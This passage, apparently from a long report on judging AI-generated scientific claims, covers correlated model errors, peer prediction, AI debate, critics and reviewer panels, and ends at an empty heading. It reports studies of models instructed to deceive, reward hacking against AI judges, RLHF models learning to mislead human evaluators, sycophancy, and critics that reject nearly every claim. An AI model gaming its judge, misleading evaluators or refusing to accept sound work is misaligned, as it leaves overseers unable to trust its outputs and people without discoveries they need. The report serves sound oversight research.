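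Liu attributes the difference to how much the models' wrong answers vary. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 3% of the science questions and 14% of a broader multiple-choice test, but on none of the 30 maths problems. So an evaluator of the SOD2 claim would learn more by giving each model the heart data and asking it to estimate the effect than by asking whether Kosmos's conclusion looks right.

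Models can still share errors when they give open-ended answers. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that when several models failed a question from a standard maths test, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when small models made rough numerical estimates, the errors of different models typically had a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.6. In the photon experiment described earlier, three of five agents independently reached the same wrong explanation.

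The models should at least work separately. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that some small models reach confident agreement on false claims when they communicate.

The most direct way to measure how strongly a panel's agreement supports a claim is to test the panel as a single evaluator on null datasets and planted effects. If all five models accept 57 of 100 correct reports and 4 of 100 false ones, the likelihood ratio for unanimous acceptance is about 14. This calculation does not require assuming that the models' judgments are independent. The estimate is rough because the true rate of unanimous acceptance for false reports could be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

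Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no known answers. The evaluator asks two models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. Exactly one is true, so if both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. Gorbett and colleagues report that up to 37% of the claims both models accepted were false, and that this check could show the figure was at least 11%. The check misses the more worrying case in which both models accept the false statement and consistently reject the true one.

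### Peer prediction

Rewarding models for agreeing would teach them to guess the popular answer. Peer prediction instead rewards an answer for helping a third party predict other answers. In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply to language models, several participants answer the same question. One of them is the source, whose answer is being scored, and another is the target. A separate model, called the expert, gives a probability for the target's answer before and after reading the source's. The source's score is:

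score = log P(target | source) − log P(target)

The score can be calculated without knowing the correct answer. If reading the source's answer raises the expert's probability from 20% to 50%, the score is log(0.5 ÷ 0.2) = 0.92, using natural logarithms. If it lowers the probability from 20% to 10%, the score is −0.69. If it doesn't change the probability, the score is 0.

An example shows why the source scores higher by reporting honestly. Suppose half of all claims are true and two models each judge them correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. When the source judges a claim true, the target agrees with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. An expert who knows this will change the estimated probability that the target judges the claim true from 50% to 68% if the source reports "true", and to 32% if it reports "false". The source's average score is then 0.07 if it reports its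 actual judgment and −0.21 if it reports the opposite. Because the logarithm is a proper scoring rule, the source does best when the expert's final probability matches the source's own.

Drazen Prelec published an earlier scheme of this kind, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. As MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* explains, each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of people will give each possible answer. An answer earns the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares, and accurate predictions earn points as well. If 30% of people give an answer and the average prediction was 15%, the answer earns log 2, or 0.69. The scheme rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's, so someone who holds a view should expect it to be more common than others predict.

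Qiu and colleagues state two theorems about honesty. The first, adapted from earlier work, assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. Under this assumption, everyone answering honestly is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by deviating alone, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average reward.

The other theorem allows beliefs to differ, provided they come from the same population, the differences between them are bounded, and there are enough participants and experts. No participant can then gain more than a small amount by deviating. Neither theorem covers participants who collude. "Honest" here means only that a model reports what it believes, so models that share a false belief can all report it and still count as honest.

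### The test on language models

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, taken from existing tests of mathematics, science, law and other fields. The participants were four copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one of which was instructed to deceive. The expert was about 60 times smaller, with 135 million parameters.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Retraining it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores recovered most of the lost accuracy. Using the verdicts of an ordinary model judge for the retraining worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

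In further tests, Qiu and colleagues varied the sizes of the participants and experts and measured how well the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. They explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and relies heavily on the source, so an honest source helps it a great deal and a deceptive one misleads it badly.

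The results are weaker for correctness than for honesty. With a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19. With a 7-billion-parameter expert it was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher, while an ordinary judge of that size reached 0.24. The results also depend on which models the tester combines. The honest answer outscored the deceptive one on 44% of the questions with the worst combination and 81% with the best.

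Qiu and colleagues used known answers only to check the results, but every question had one, so their success is indirect evidence about discoveries. Models trained on similar textbooks have often learned the same correct answer to a textbook question, so their honest answers help predict each other. With a new hypothesis about SOD2, the models may share only the assumptions already in the literature. The deceptive models in most of the tests were also concealing answers they could have given, whereas a false discovery claim may be a sincere mistake.

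### Coordinating on something cheap

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, raise the main objection, using the example of students who grade each other's essays. Reading an essay carefully takes effort, but anyone can see its length or grammatical errors at a glance. If everyone grades by length, the grades will predict each other very well but be a poor measure of quality.

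In the earlier example, careful, honest judgment scored an average of 0.07 per claim. Suppose both models instead answer "true" whenever a claim mentions a well-known gene, which half of the claims do. Once the expert has learned this, they can predict each model's answer from the other's with certainty, and the score rises to log 2, or 0.69, about ten times as much for less work. Gao and colleagues prove that any scheme that relies only on participants' reports, with no advance information about how those reports are distributed, has settings in which everyone scores higher by reporting a signal that takes little effort to obtain than by reporting the truth.

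Language models may do this without planning to. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models a string of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with a correlation as high as 0.35. Something similar can happen in training. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the Bayesian truth serum to train a model, describes a group of answers that had all collapsed onto one option but still earned a generous score because the predictions had not also collapsed.

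Gao and colleagues recommend spot checks. A trusted evaluator grades a random sample of the items. Participants are paid for matching those grades and receive a flat amount for every other item. If careful work costs the equivalent of $2 and raises the expected payment on a checked item by $20, checking 10% of items is enough to make the effort worthwhile. They prove that this scheme takes no more checking than combining spot checks with any of the peer prediction schemes they examined, and gives a stronger guarantee. Under peer prediction, the checks have to outweigh the reward for going along with the group, which flat pay removes.

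There are several replies. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) notes that supporters of peer prediction usually assume participants can't tell questions apart without the private information the scheme is meant to elicit. An evaluator can come closer to meeting this assumption by rewording claims and removing names, though a model must still read the claim. An expert that never learns the participants' shortcut won't reward it, at least until someone trains the expert on the participants' answers. Gao and colleagues prove that participants can benefit from coordinating, not that they always will. In the studies of people that they cite, some groups reported truthfully and another colluded.

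Qiu and colleagues offer some evidence that their scores measure more than similarity to the majority. Honest models still scored higher than deceptive ones when the models came from different families, and when there were equal numbers of each. But in one test with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher once they made up at least half of the group.

The strongest argument against relying on spot checks is that they need someone who can find the right answer. An evaluator can mix claims that are testable now with ones that aren't and reward a model only on the testable ones, but if the model can tell them apart, the rewards give it no incentive to be careful with the rest. For example, a model could easily recognise that nobody will check a claim about how life on Earth began. A later section returns to rewards based on audits.

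### A lone correct claim

Suppose one model finds a true hypothesis and the other four reject it. With the numbers from the opening example, each rejection has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1/4. If the errors are independent, the endorsement and the four rejections combine to 4 × (1/4)⁴ = 1/64, and the probability drops from 1% to about 1 in 6,300. If the four rejections are copies of a single judgment, they count as one rejection, which cancels the endorsement and leaves the probability at 1%. Correlation therefore weakens unanimous rejection just as it weakens unanimous support. For example, if four models reject a claim because it contradicts the same textbook, their rejections count as roughly one.

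Peer prediction will often give a low score to a model that disagrees with all the others. If the expert was 90% sure that the others would say "false", and the lone "true" lowers this to 80%, the score is log(0.8 ÷ 0.9) = −0.12. Qiu and colleagues note that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. A detailed answer that explains the common mistake could therefore help the expert predict the other answers, and so earn a good score. Their closest test to this case had one honest model among three deceptive ones. The method favoured the deceptive models when the expert had 7 billion parameters, and gave mixed results with a much smaller expert.

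In 2017, Prelec and two colleagues proposed recovering such minorities' answers by choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, many people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg also expect most others to say Philadelphia, so "Harrisburg" is more popular than predicted.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried this rule on five open models and found no consistent benefit. On a small set of yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the rule gave the wrong answer 80% of the time. The rule depends on a minority that answers correctly and predicts that the majority will not, and the researchers conclude that groups of language models rarely contain such a minority. A model that makes a real discovery might be an exception if it can explain why the other models would reject the discovery.

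Majority votes sometimes discard correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. The correct dissenters may have been lucky, since at least one of 15 random guesses on a four-option question would be right 98.7% of the time. When only one model endorses a claim, that could also be luck, so before discarding the claim or paying for an experiment, the evaluator should ask that model for its reasons and for a prediction that the others would expect to fail.

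## Setting critics against a claim

Asking a lone model for its reasons helps only if someone then tries to break them. In adversarial review, a critic looks for what is wrong with a claim, and a judge decides whether the objections succeed. The judge may know less than both the author and the critic, so a lot depends on what the judge sees and what counts as a refutation:

| Form of review | What the judge sees | What counts as a refutation |
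|---|---|---|
| One critic | The claim, its evidence and a list of objections | An objection that the judge can confirm and the conclusion can't survive |
| Two debaters | Two opposed cases, with each side's replies | A disputed step that turns out to be false when the judge checks it |
| A panel of reviewers | Several separate reviews, usually with scores | A specific fault that someone confirms (a low average score is only a warning) |
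| A critic who must produce a failed prediction | A prediction written in advance, and the result | A result that the claim ruled out |

An objection is itself a claim, and it can be wrong too.

### How a debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems whose work people can't check directly. Two systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

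"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two systems debate where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first system objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to find out how long the express service takes, rather than compare everything about the two places.

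Counting prime numbers shows more exactly why one disputed step can be easier to judge than a whole argument. Suppose one system, Alice, states how many primes there are among the first million whole numbers, and the other, Bob, thinks she is wrong. Alice must also say how many are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob picks it. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime instead of testing a million.

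The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this assumption as something to test in each setting. In their first experiment, the judge was a program that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels.

Debate also needs evidence that the debaters can reveal but can't fake. Irving and colleagues point out that it is useless to debate how a coin landed if nobody ever shows the coin. If a debate about the SOD2 claim depended on whether the code adjusts for age, the judge could open the code and check, but the judge would have no evidence to check if it depended on the result of a trial that nobody has run.

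### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob could win the prime-counting debate only because he knew which half was wrong. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew contained an error but neither could locate it, a difficulty called the obfuscated arguments problem.

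A simple example uses a very large number. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and finding them may be beyond any computer. A dishonest debater can still argue that the number has no prime factors because there are none below a certain point and none above it. At least one of those statements is false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number. The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint in return, that the proof behind the quick test must contain a mistake somewhere.

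The judge then sees two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists that some step is wrong but can't point to it. Checking steps at random barely helps. If one of 1,000 steps is false, checking 20 gives a 2% chance of finding it. An evaluator could face the same problem with a 12-hour Kosmos run if an expert is confident the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty line among thousands.

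Barnes and Christiano conclude that an argument deserves trust only if it is small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that overturning it would take many flaws. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI can't always write out the whole argument for the judge, because the version a person could check may be too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

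### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which a prover gains nothing by hiding a flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each of them is. Alice picks one, says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further. They repeat this until the claim is small enough for a person to judge. Alice earns points only when she is right about the direction of Bob's error.

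Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten smaller claims is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. If Alice says that one of his probabilities is too low and a person then settles that claim, she gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points one time in ten. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so she gains nothing on average by hiding the flaw, even though Bob hasn't found it.

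Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice splits each claim into only a few parts, Bob can generally keep her from gaining almost anything by a false claim, using computing power comparable to hers. An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole.

In one example of a stable argument, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most 20%, however the errors are related. An argument that depends on all 20 of its steps is much more fragile, because a 5% chance of error in each step could add up to a 100% chance that at least one step is wrong.

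A true claim loses if the only arguments for it are unstable, so the method errs towards rejection. That could be a serious problem in science, where a new claim often depends on a single chain of reasoning. The guaranteed reward for honesty can also be so small that it would be hard to detect in training. It is only 1/4,096 of a point for arguments that are as stable as the drug example and split five levels deep.

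The guarantee is a theorem and has not yet been tested experimentally. In an earlier version of the paper, the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of the authors found and corrected the error.

### What debates did for judges

The first strong results with language models came from reading comprehension. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. Two AI debaters had the text, argued for different answers and could show the judges quotations that software had verified. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% with a debate. AI judges were right 48% of the time without help and 76% with a debate.

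The researchers also tried consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. Human judges were correct 78% of the time and AI judges 54%. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the AI judges' accuracy, while making the consultants more persuasive reduced it.

The judges may have gained mostly from seeing the relevant passages. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy and with judges who answered alone. Debate beat answering alone when the judge lacked the text, but results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. An evaluator who has the author's data and code is usually as well informed as the debaters.

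Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked at why the results vary. A strong model proposed solutions to programming problems or visual puzzles, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model that could see everything the stronger model saw judged the solutions. Compared with consultancy, adding the critic reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of five model pairings, while the judge rejected about as many right answers.

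In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked the solution much less often after a critique, and treated the critic's opinion as evidence. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the explanation is plausible, and an evaluator can test both conditions before relying on a critic. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough.

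Debate can also be part of training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker model, the judge, accepted its answers. Without a critic, the model learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted. With a critic that was rewarded when the judge rejected an answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%.

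The critics needed a 150-word limit. In early runs without one, they won almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. The researchers also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

### How close the test questions come to open science

Of these experiments, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to judging scientific claims. It covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

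Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The gain within the debate group was statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. Those scores are consistent with 53 correct answers out of 92 for debate and 39 out of 80 for consultancy. Judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time after reading a debate. Those who reported at least 85% confidence afterwards were 75% accurate, but they made up only about a quarter of the group.

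AI judges had less room to improve, because many could already give the right answers. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used disputed factual claims, human judges reached 70.1% accuracy after a debate, and AI judges told to adopt human personas reached 78.5%.

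All of these questions had known answers, and the debaters could often draw on published facts. Debaters arguing about whether SOD2 protects the heart would have no such fact to draw on. The experiments with code and mathematics are a better guide to judging an agent's analysis, because a critic can point to a line of code and the judge can run it. No experiment has yet shown that debate helps a judge when the deciding evidence doesn't exist.

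### What a single critic misses

A critic's failure to find faults in a claim is reassuring only if the critic usually finds real ones. In 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough for a correction or retraction, and the best model scored only about 21%. Over eight runs, the models rarely found the same error again. Current models are much stronger, but repeating a review and comparing the results is still an easy way to measure how much a critic overlooks.

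Critics could save the most money by finding faults before anyone runs an experiment. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the results from 1,099 machine-learning papers submitted to a conference and asked 12 models whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. They classed 641 of the proposals as sound and 458 as unsound, based on the conference reviewers' soundness scores.

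With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals but also 74.0% of the unsound ones, on average. When told to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, they approved 36.2% of the sound proposals and 19.9% of the unsound ones. Sound proposals were therefore about 1.2 times as likely to be approved as unsound ones with the ordinary prompt, and 1.8 times as likely with the strict one. If one proposal in ten were sound, an approval would raise the probability of soundness from 10% to 12% with the ordinary prompt or 17% with the strict one, which is too low to justify much spending.

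The labels are imperfect because the conference reviewers had seen the results. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. With the ordinary prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. The models could recognise crude faults. When the team gave 100 sound proposals experiments that badly mismatched their hypotheses, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Testing it only on such obvious flaws would have overstated its ability as a critic.

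### Panels of reviewers

A panel can reduce the effect of one unusual reviewer, but its verdict depends on who is on it. Agents4Science, a conference held online in October 2025, accepted papers written mainly by AI and used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as reviewers. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, describe how the three scored 253 papers from 1 to 6. Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers with the highest average scores:

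| AI reviewer | Average score, all 253 papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The average correlation between two AI reviewers' scores was 0.48, so they partly agreed on which papers were better but disagreed widely on how good they were. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", whereas the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only the favourable results.

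The comparison with humans is probably unfair to Gemini. Papers reached the human reviewers only if their AI scores averaged at least 4, which favours papers that Gemini had overrated or that GPT-5 had scored unusually high. A consistently generous reviewer can also be useful if it ranks papers correctly, since an organiser can subtract the excess from its scores.

The written objections were often more useful than the scores, since some identified faults that anyone can confirm in a minute. All three AI reviewers found contradictions between one paper's abstract and its contents, and one reviewer noticed that a paper gave the same statistic as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table.

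Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, found similar differences among 12 models that reviewed 898 conference papers. Most gave higher ratings than the human reviewers, especially to weaker papers, but GPT-5.4 was about half a point stricter on a ten-point scale at two of the three conferences studied. Nearly all the models criticized unclear writing less than people did, and several put more criticism on missing details needed to repeat the work. AI reviewers may be a useful addition to human ones, though presentation can make their reviews more favorable, as the next section explains.

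Panel members should vote before they talk. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5% for small groups that voted after reading a debate, and discussion added nothing to what people had gained from the debate.

Discussion could even do harm among AI judges that the researchers had given true or false beliefs. In panels of seven copies of one model, outnumbered judges abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels drawn from five different models, they abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

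### A critic that rejects everything

Suppose a critic reviews 200 claims, of which 20 are true, and rejects them all:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 0 | 20 |
| False claims | 0 | 180 |

A critic that rejects all 200 claims, 20 of which are true, is correct in 90% of its verdicts but finds no discoveries. A more useful critic might accept 15 of the true claims and 27 of the false ones. Only 84% of its verdicts are correct, and 64% of the claims it accepts are false, but it is five times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one (a likelihood ratio of 5). If a follow-up test costs $100,000, testing the 42 accepted claims would yield 15 discoveries at $280,000 each, compared with $1 million each for testing all 200.

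The false discovery rate doesn't show what is wrong with the first critic. Because that critic accepts no claims, the false share of its accepted claims is 0 ÷ 0. Statisticians usually count that share as 0, which would be a perfect score.

A strict prompt can make a critic useless. In the test by Ho and colleagues, GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, sound or unsound, under the strict prompt. With the ordinary prompt, it had been a mediocre critic, approving 74.6% of the sound proposals and 35.4% of the unsound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 improved under the strict prompt, approving 66.4% of the sound proposals and 27.8% of the unsound ones. An evaluator therefore has to test each combination of model and prompt.

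*Propose, Critique, Falsify* (2026) tested whether teams of AI agents that propose, criticise and try to refute claims make fewer false discoveries. The tests used five models and covered biomedical claims, simulated statistical experiments and judgments of novelty. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became so cautious that they often answered "uncertain", which left the false discovery rate undefined in many conditions. GPT-5.4 accepted nearly every claim and had a false discovery rate of 0.75. Having a model repeatedly refine its own work increased false discoveries in every model tested.

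An evaluator should count "uncertain" as a third verdict and report how often the critic gives it for true claims and for false ones. Answering "uncertain" can be sensible, but a critic that does so for every true claim identifies no more discoveries than one that rejects them all.

### Requiring a failed prediction

Critics can raise objections that nobody can settle, so a stricter rule requires them to name an observation the claim rules out and then show that it occurs. If the claim is that a computer program is correct, the critic must find an input that makes it give the wrong answer, which anyone can check by running the program. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, 2025) describes a test of this kind on incorrect solutions to programming problems. The best agents found such an input for fewer than 9% of the solutions, although their ratings implied that they could solve up to 48%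 of the problems themselves. Those models are now old, but the result shows that solving a problem and refuting a wrong solution are different skills.

An author can make a critic's job easier by stating in advance which observation would prove the claim wrong. The author then can't reinterpret the claim after an unwelcome result. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, built a benchmark that requires every research proposal to include such a statement. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* argues that many AI-assisted analyses lack results from tests that could have falsified them, because nobody ran or published those tests.

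For the SOD2 claim, the author might predict that people with gene variants that raise SOD2 levels have less heart scarring. If a study finds no such difference, how much that counts against the claim depends on the study's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose the study would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time if the claim were false. With 90% power, a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.1, and cuts the odds that the claim is true roughly tenfold. With 30% power, the ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.74, and the odds fall by only about a quarter. The critic should therefore state the power before anyone sees the result.

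### Running the review

**Choosing the critic.** The critic should be a different model from the author, or a person, because a model may well overlook its own mistake. Different models also share errors. The critic should write its objections before reading the author's defence. To check whether the critic is better than the judge at telling true claims from false ones, the evaluator can test both on null datasets and planted effects.

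The critic and the judge both need the data, the code and the full log, because the AI auditor described earlier did little better than chance when it had only the paper. The judge has to open these files, since a judge who only weighs the critic's tone against the author's will gain little.

**Stating each objection so that it can fail.** One objection to the SOD2 claim is that age explains the link, so the association should disappear when the analysis compares only people of similar ages. The judge can run that analysis, but couldn't check a vaguer objection such as "the analysis may be confounded." If the association disappears, the data no longer support the claim, though SOD2 may still protect the heart. If it remains clearly visible, the objection fails, and the judge should record that too.

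**Paying for valid objections.** A critic that earns a point for every objection will raise as many as it can. Suppose instead that it earns 1 point for an objection that the judge confirms and loses c points for one that fails. An objection with probability p of being valid is then worth raising only if:

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

If the penalty c for a false objection is 1, the critic should object when it is more than 50% sure of a flaw. If c is 0.25, it should object when it is more than 20% sure. A low penalty makes sense when objections are quick to check and a missed flaw would do a lot of harm. The judge should also confirm that the flaw affects the conclusion, or the critic can earn points by reporting misprints.

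**Scoring both kinds of error.** The critic's test should include true claims as well as false ones, and some of the false ones should have subtle flaws. If the critic rejects 95 of 100 false claims and 90 of 100 true ones, its rejection has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, and hardly changes the odds that a claim is true. Its acceptance is slightly more informative, with a ratio of 10 ÷ 5 = 2. A critic that rejects 80 of the false claims and 20 of the true ones accepts four times as many false claims, but both of its verdicts are more informative, with a ratio of 4 for acceptance and 0.25 for rejection.

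## Keeping persuasion from being rewarded

The system that makes a claim responds to rewards just as a critic does. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which each answer gets a score and the system becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. If the score depends on whether a judge accepts a claim, the system learns to do whatever gets claims accepted. Making true claims is one way, but sounding certain or agreeing with the judge may also work, and both take less work than doing the research.

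A team also rewards persuasion, without any training, when it generates 100 reports and publishes the one its reviewers like best. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the system isn't trying to deceive anyone.

Flattery is a familiar example of persuasion being rewarded. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's human preference data in which evaluators tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. The same problem can affect scientific claims, because some developers of research systems use AI-written reviews as the reward for improving a paper, according to the survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026).

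### How much of a high score is persuasion

Suppose a judge's score is the sum of two things: truth, meaning how well the evidence really supports the claim, and persuasiveness. Across a system's outputs the two are independent and follow bell curves, with a variance of 1 for truth and 4 for persuasiveness. The score then has a variance of 5, and truth's share of any excess over the average score is, on average:

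variance of truth ÷ variance of score = 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 1/5

An output selected for scoring 5 points above average is therefore likely to be about 1 point better supported than average and 4 points more persuasive.

The next table shows what happens when a team keeps only the highest-scoring output. In the third row, the team uses a better judge that is half as easily swayed, which cuts the variance of persuasiveness from 4 to 1.

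| Selection | Average gain in truth | Average gain in persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Best of 10,000 | 1.7 | 6.9 |
| Best of 100, better judge | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Best of 100, judge who sees only truth | 2.5 | 0 |

Stricter selection yields better-supported claims, but persuasion still accounts for four-fifths of the excess. Generating 100 times as many outputs helps slightly less than using the better judge.

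The share stays constant only because both qualities follow bell curves. If extreme persuasiveness is much more common than extreme truth, perhaps because a few outputs contain something the judge finds convincing whether or not it is true, the highest scores will come almost entirely from persuasiveness. Selecting more strictly can then make the selected outputs less true, until they are no better supported than an average output.

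Training can do more damage than selection because it changes what the system produces. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, similarly describe a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. They call it reward hacking when training increases the bias without improving true quality.

Researchers trained a small model with an AI judge and secretly added a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as the model praising its own answer. In six of eight set-ups, the model learned to exploit the bonus while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell. On a test of medical questions, ordinary training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

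The model tended to exploit a feature sooner if it was already more common in good answers. In one task, certain words were slightly more common in good answers, and the model began exploiting them after 116 training steps. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the model began exploiting it after 478 steps. The features that judges have most reason to trust may therefore be the first to stop indicating quality.

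### An experiment with human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the usual evidence that this happens with human judges. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one of the paper's two tasks, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote computer programs.

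The rewards came from automatic substitutes for human approval. For the questions, models trained to imitate people's judgments set the reward. Programs earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests, since people in a pilot study mostly ran a few simple tests. Afterwards, 45 people judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups, but people approved of more outputs. A false acceptance here is a wrong output that an evaluator judged to be correct:

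| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | False acceptances before | False acceptances after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't being lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

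Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that bugs may account for much of this effect. They explain in a longer post on the forum LessWrong that the training code kept only about the first tenth of a typical passage, so the model usually lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received none of the passage. In their reruns, the trained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

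They then gave the full passage to the reward model and to a newer language model that could reason step by step. Accuracy now rose along with the reward, though they reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. They also found that the code had cut off about 30% of the programming problems. The original team replied that such cuts are common in training software, and that a reward model without the passage imitates people who have no time to read it.

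The 2024 figures are therefore a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary training. But the faulty set-up is more like an uncheckable discovery claim than the repaired set-up is. Neither the model nor its judge could find out the answer, so there was little to reward except a convincing argument.

### Training with AI judges

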